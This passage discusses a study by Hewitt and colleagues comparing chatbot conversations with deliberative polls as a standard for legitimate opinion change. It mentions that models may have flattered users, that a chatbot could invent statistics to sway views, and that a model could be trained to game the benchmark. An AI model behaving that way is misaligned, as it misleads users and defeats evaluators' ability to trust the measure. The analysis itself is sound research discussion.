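The increase in spread wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it could be partly chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fits other evidence of sycophancy, but they didn't test this. If the models did, a conversation could move the average in the same direction as a poll without people meeting anyone who disagrees.

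Agreement with a poll is imperfect evidence that an influence is legitimate, because different processes can produce the same average. A chatbot that invents statistics could raise support for a wealth tax by as much as honest debate among a poll's participants would. Disagreement doesn't prove that an influence is illegitimate either, since a chatbot might give people accurate information that the poll's participants never heard.

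The polls aren't a neutral standard either. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and the idea that open debate makes opinions legitimate belongs to a liberal democratic tradition that not everyone shares. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Half of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot's maker has an interest in the answers.

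They suggest using the benchmark to notice suspicious differences and investigate them, and warn against training models to score well on it. A model trained that way could reproduce the results of deliberation without giving its users any practice in deliberating.
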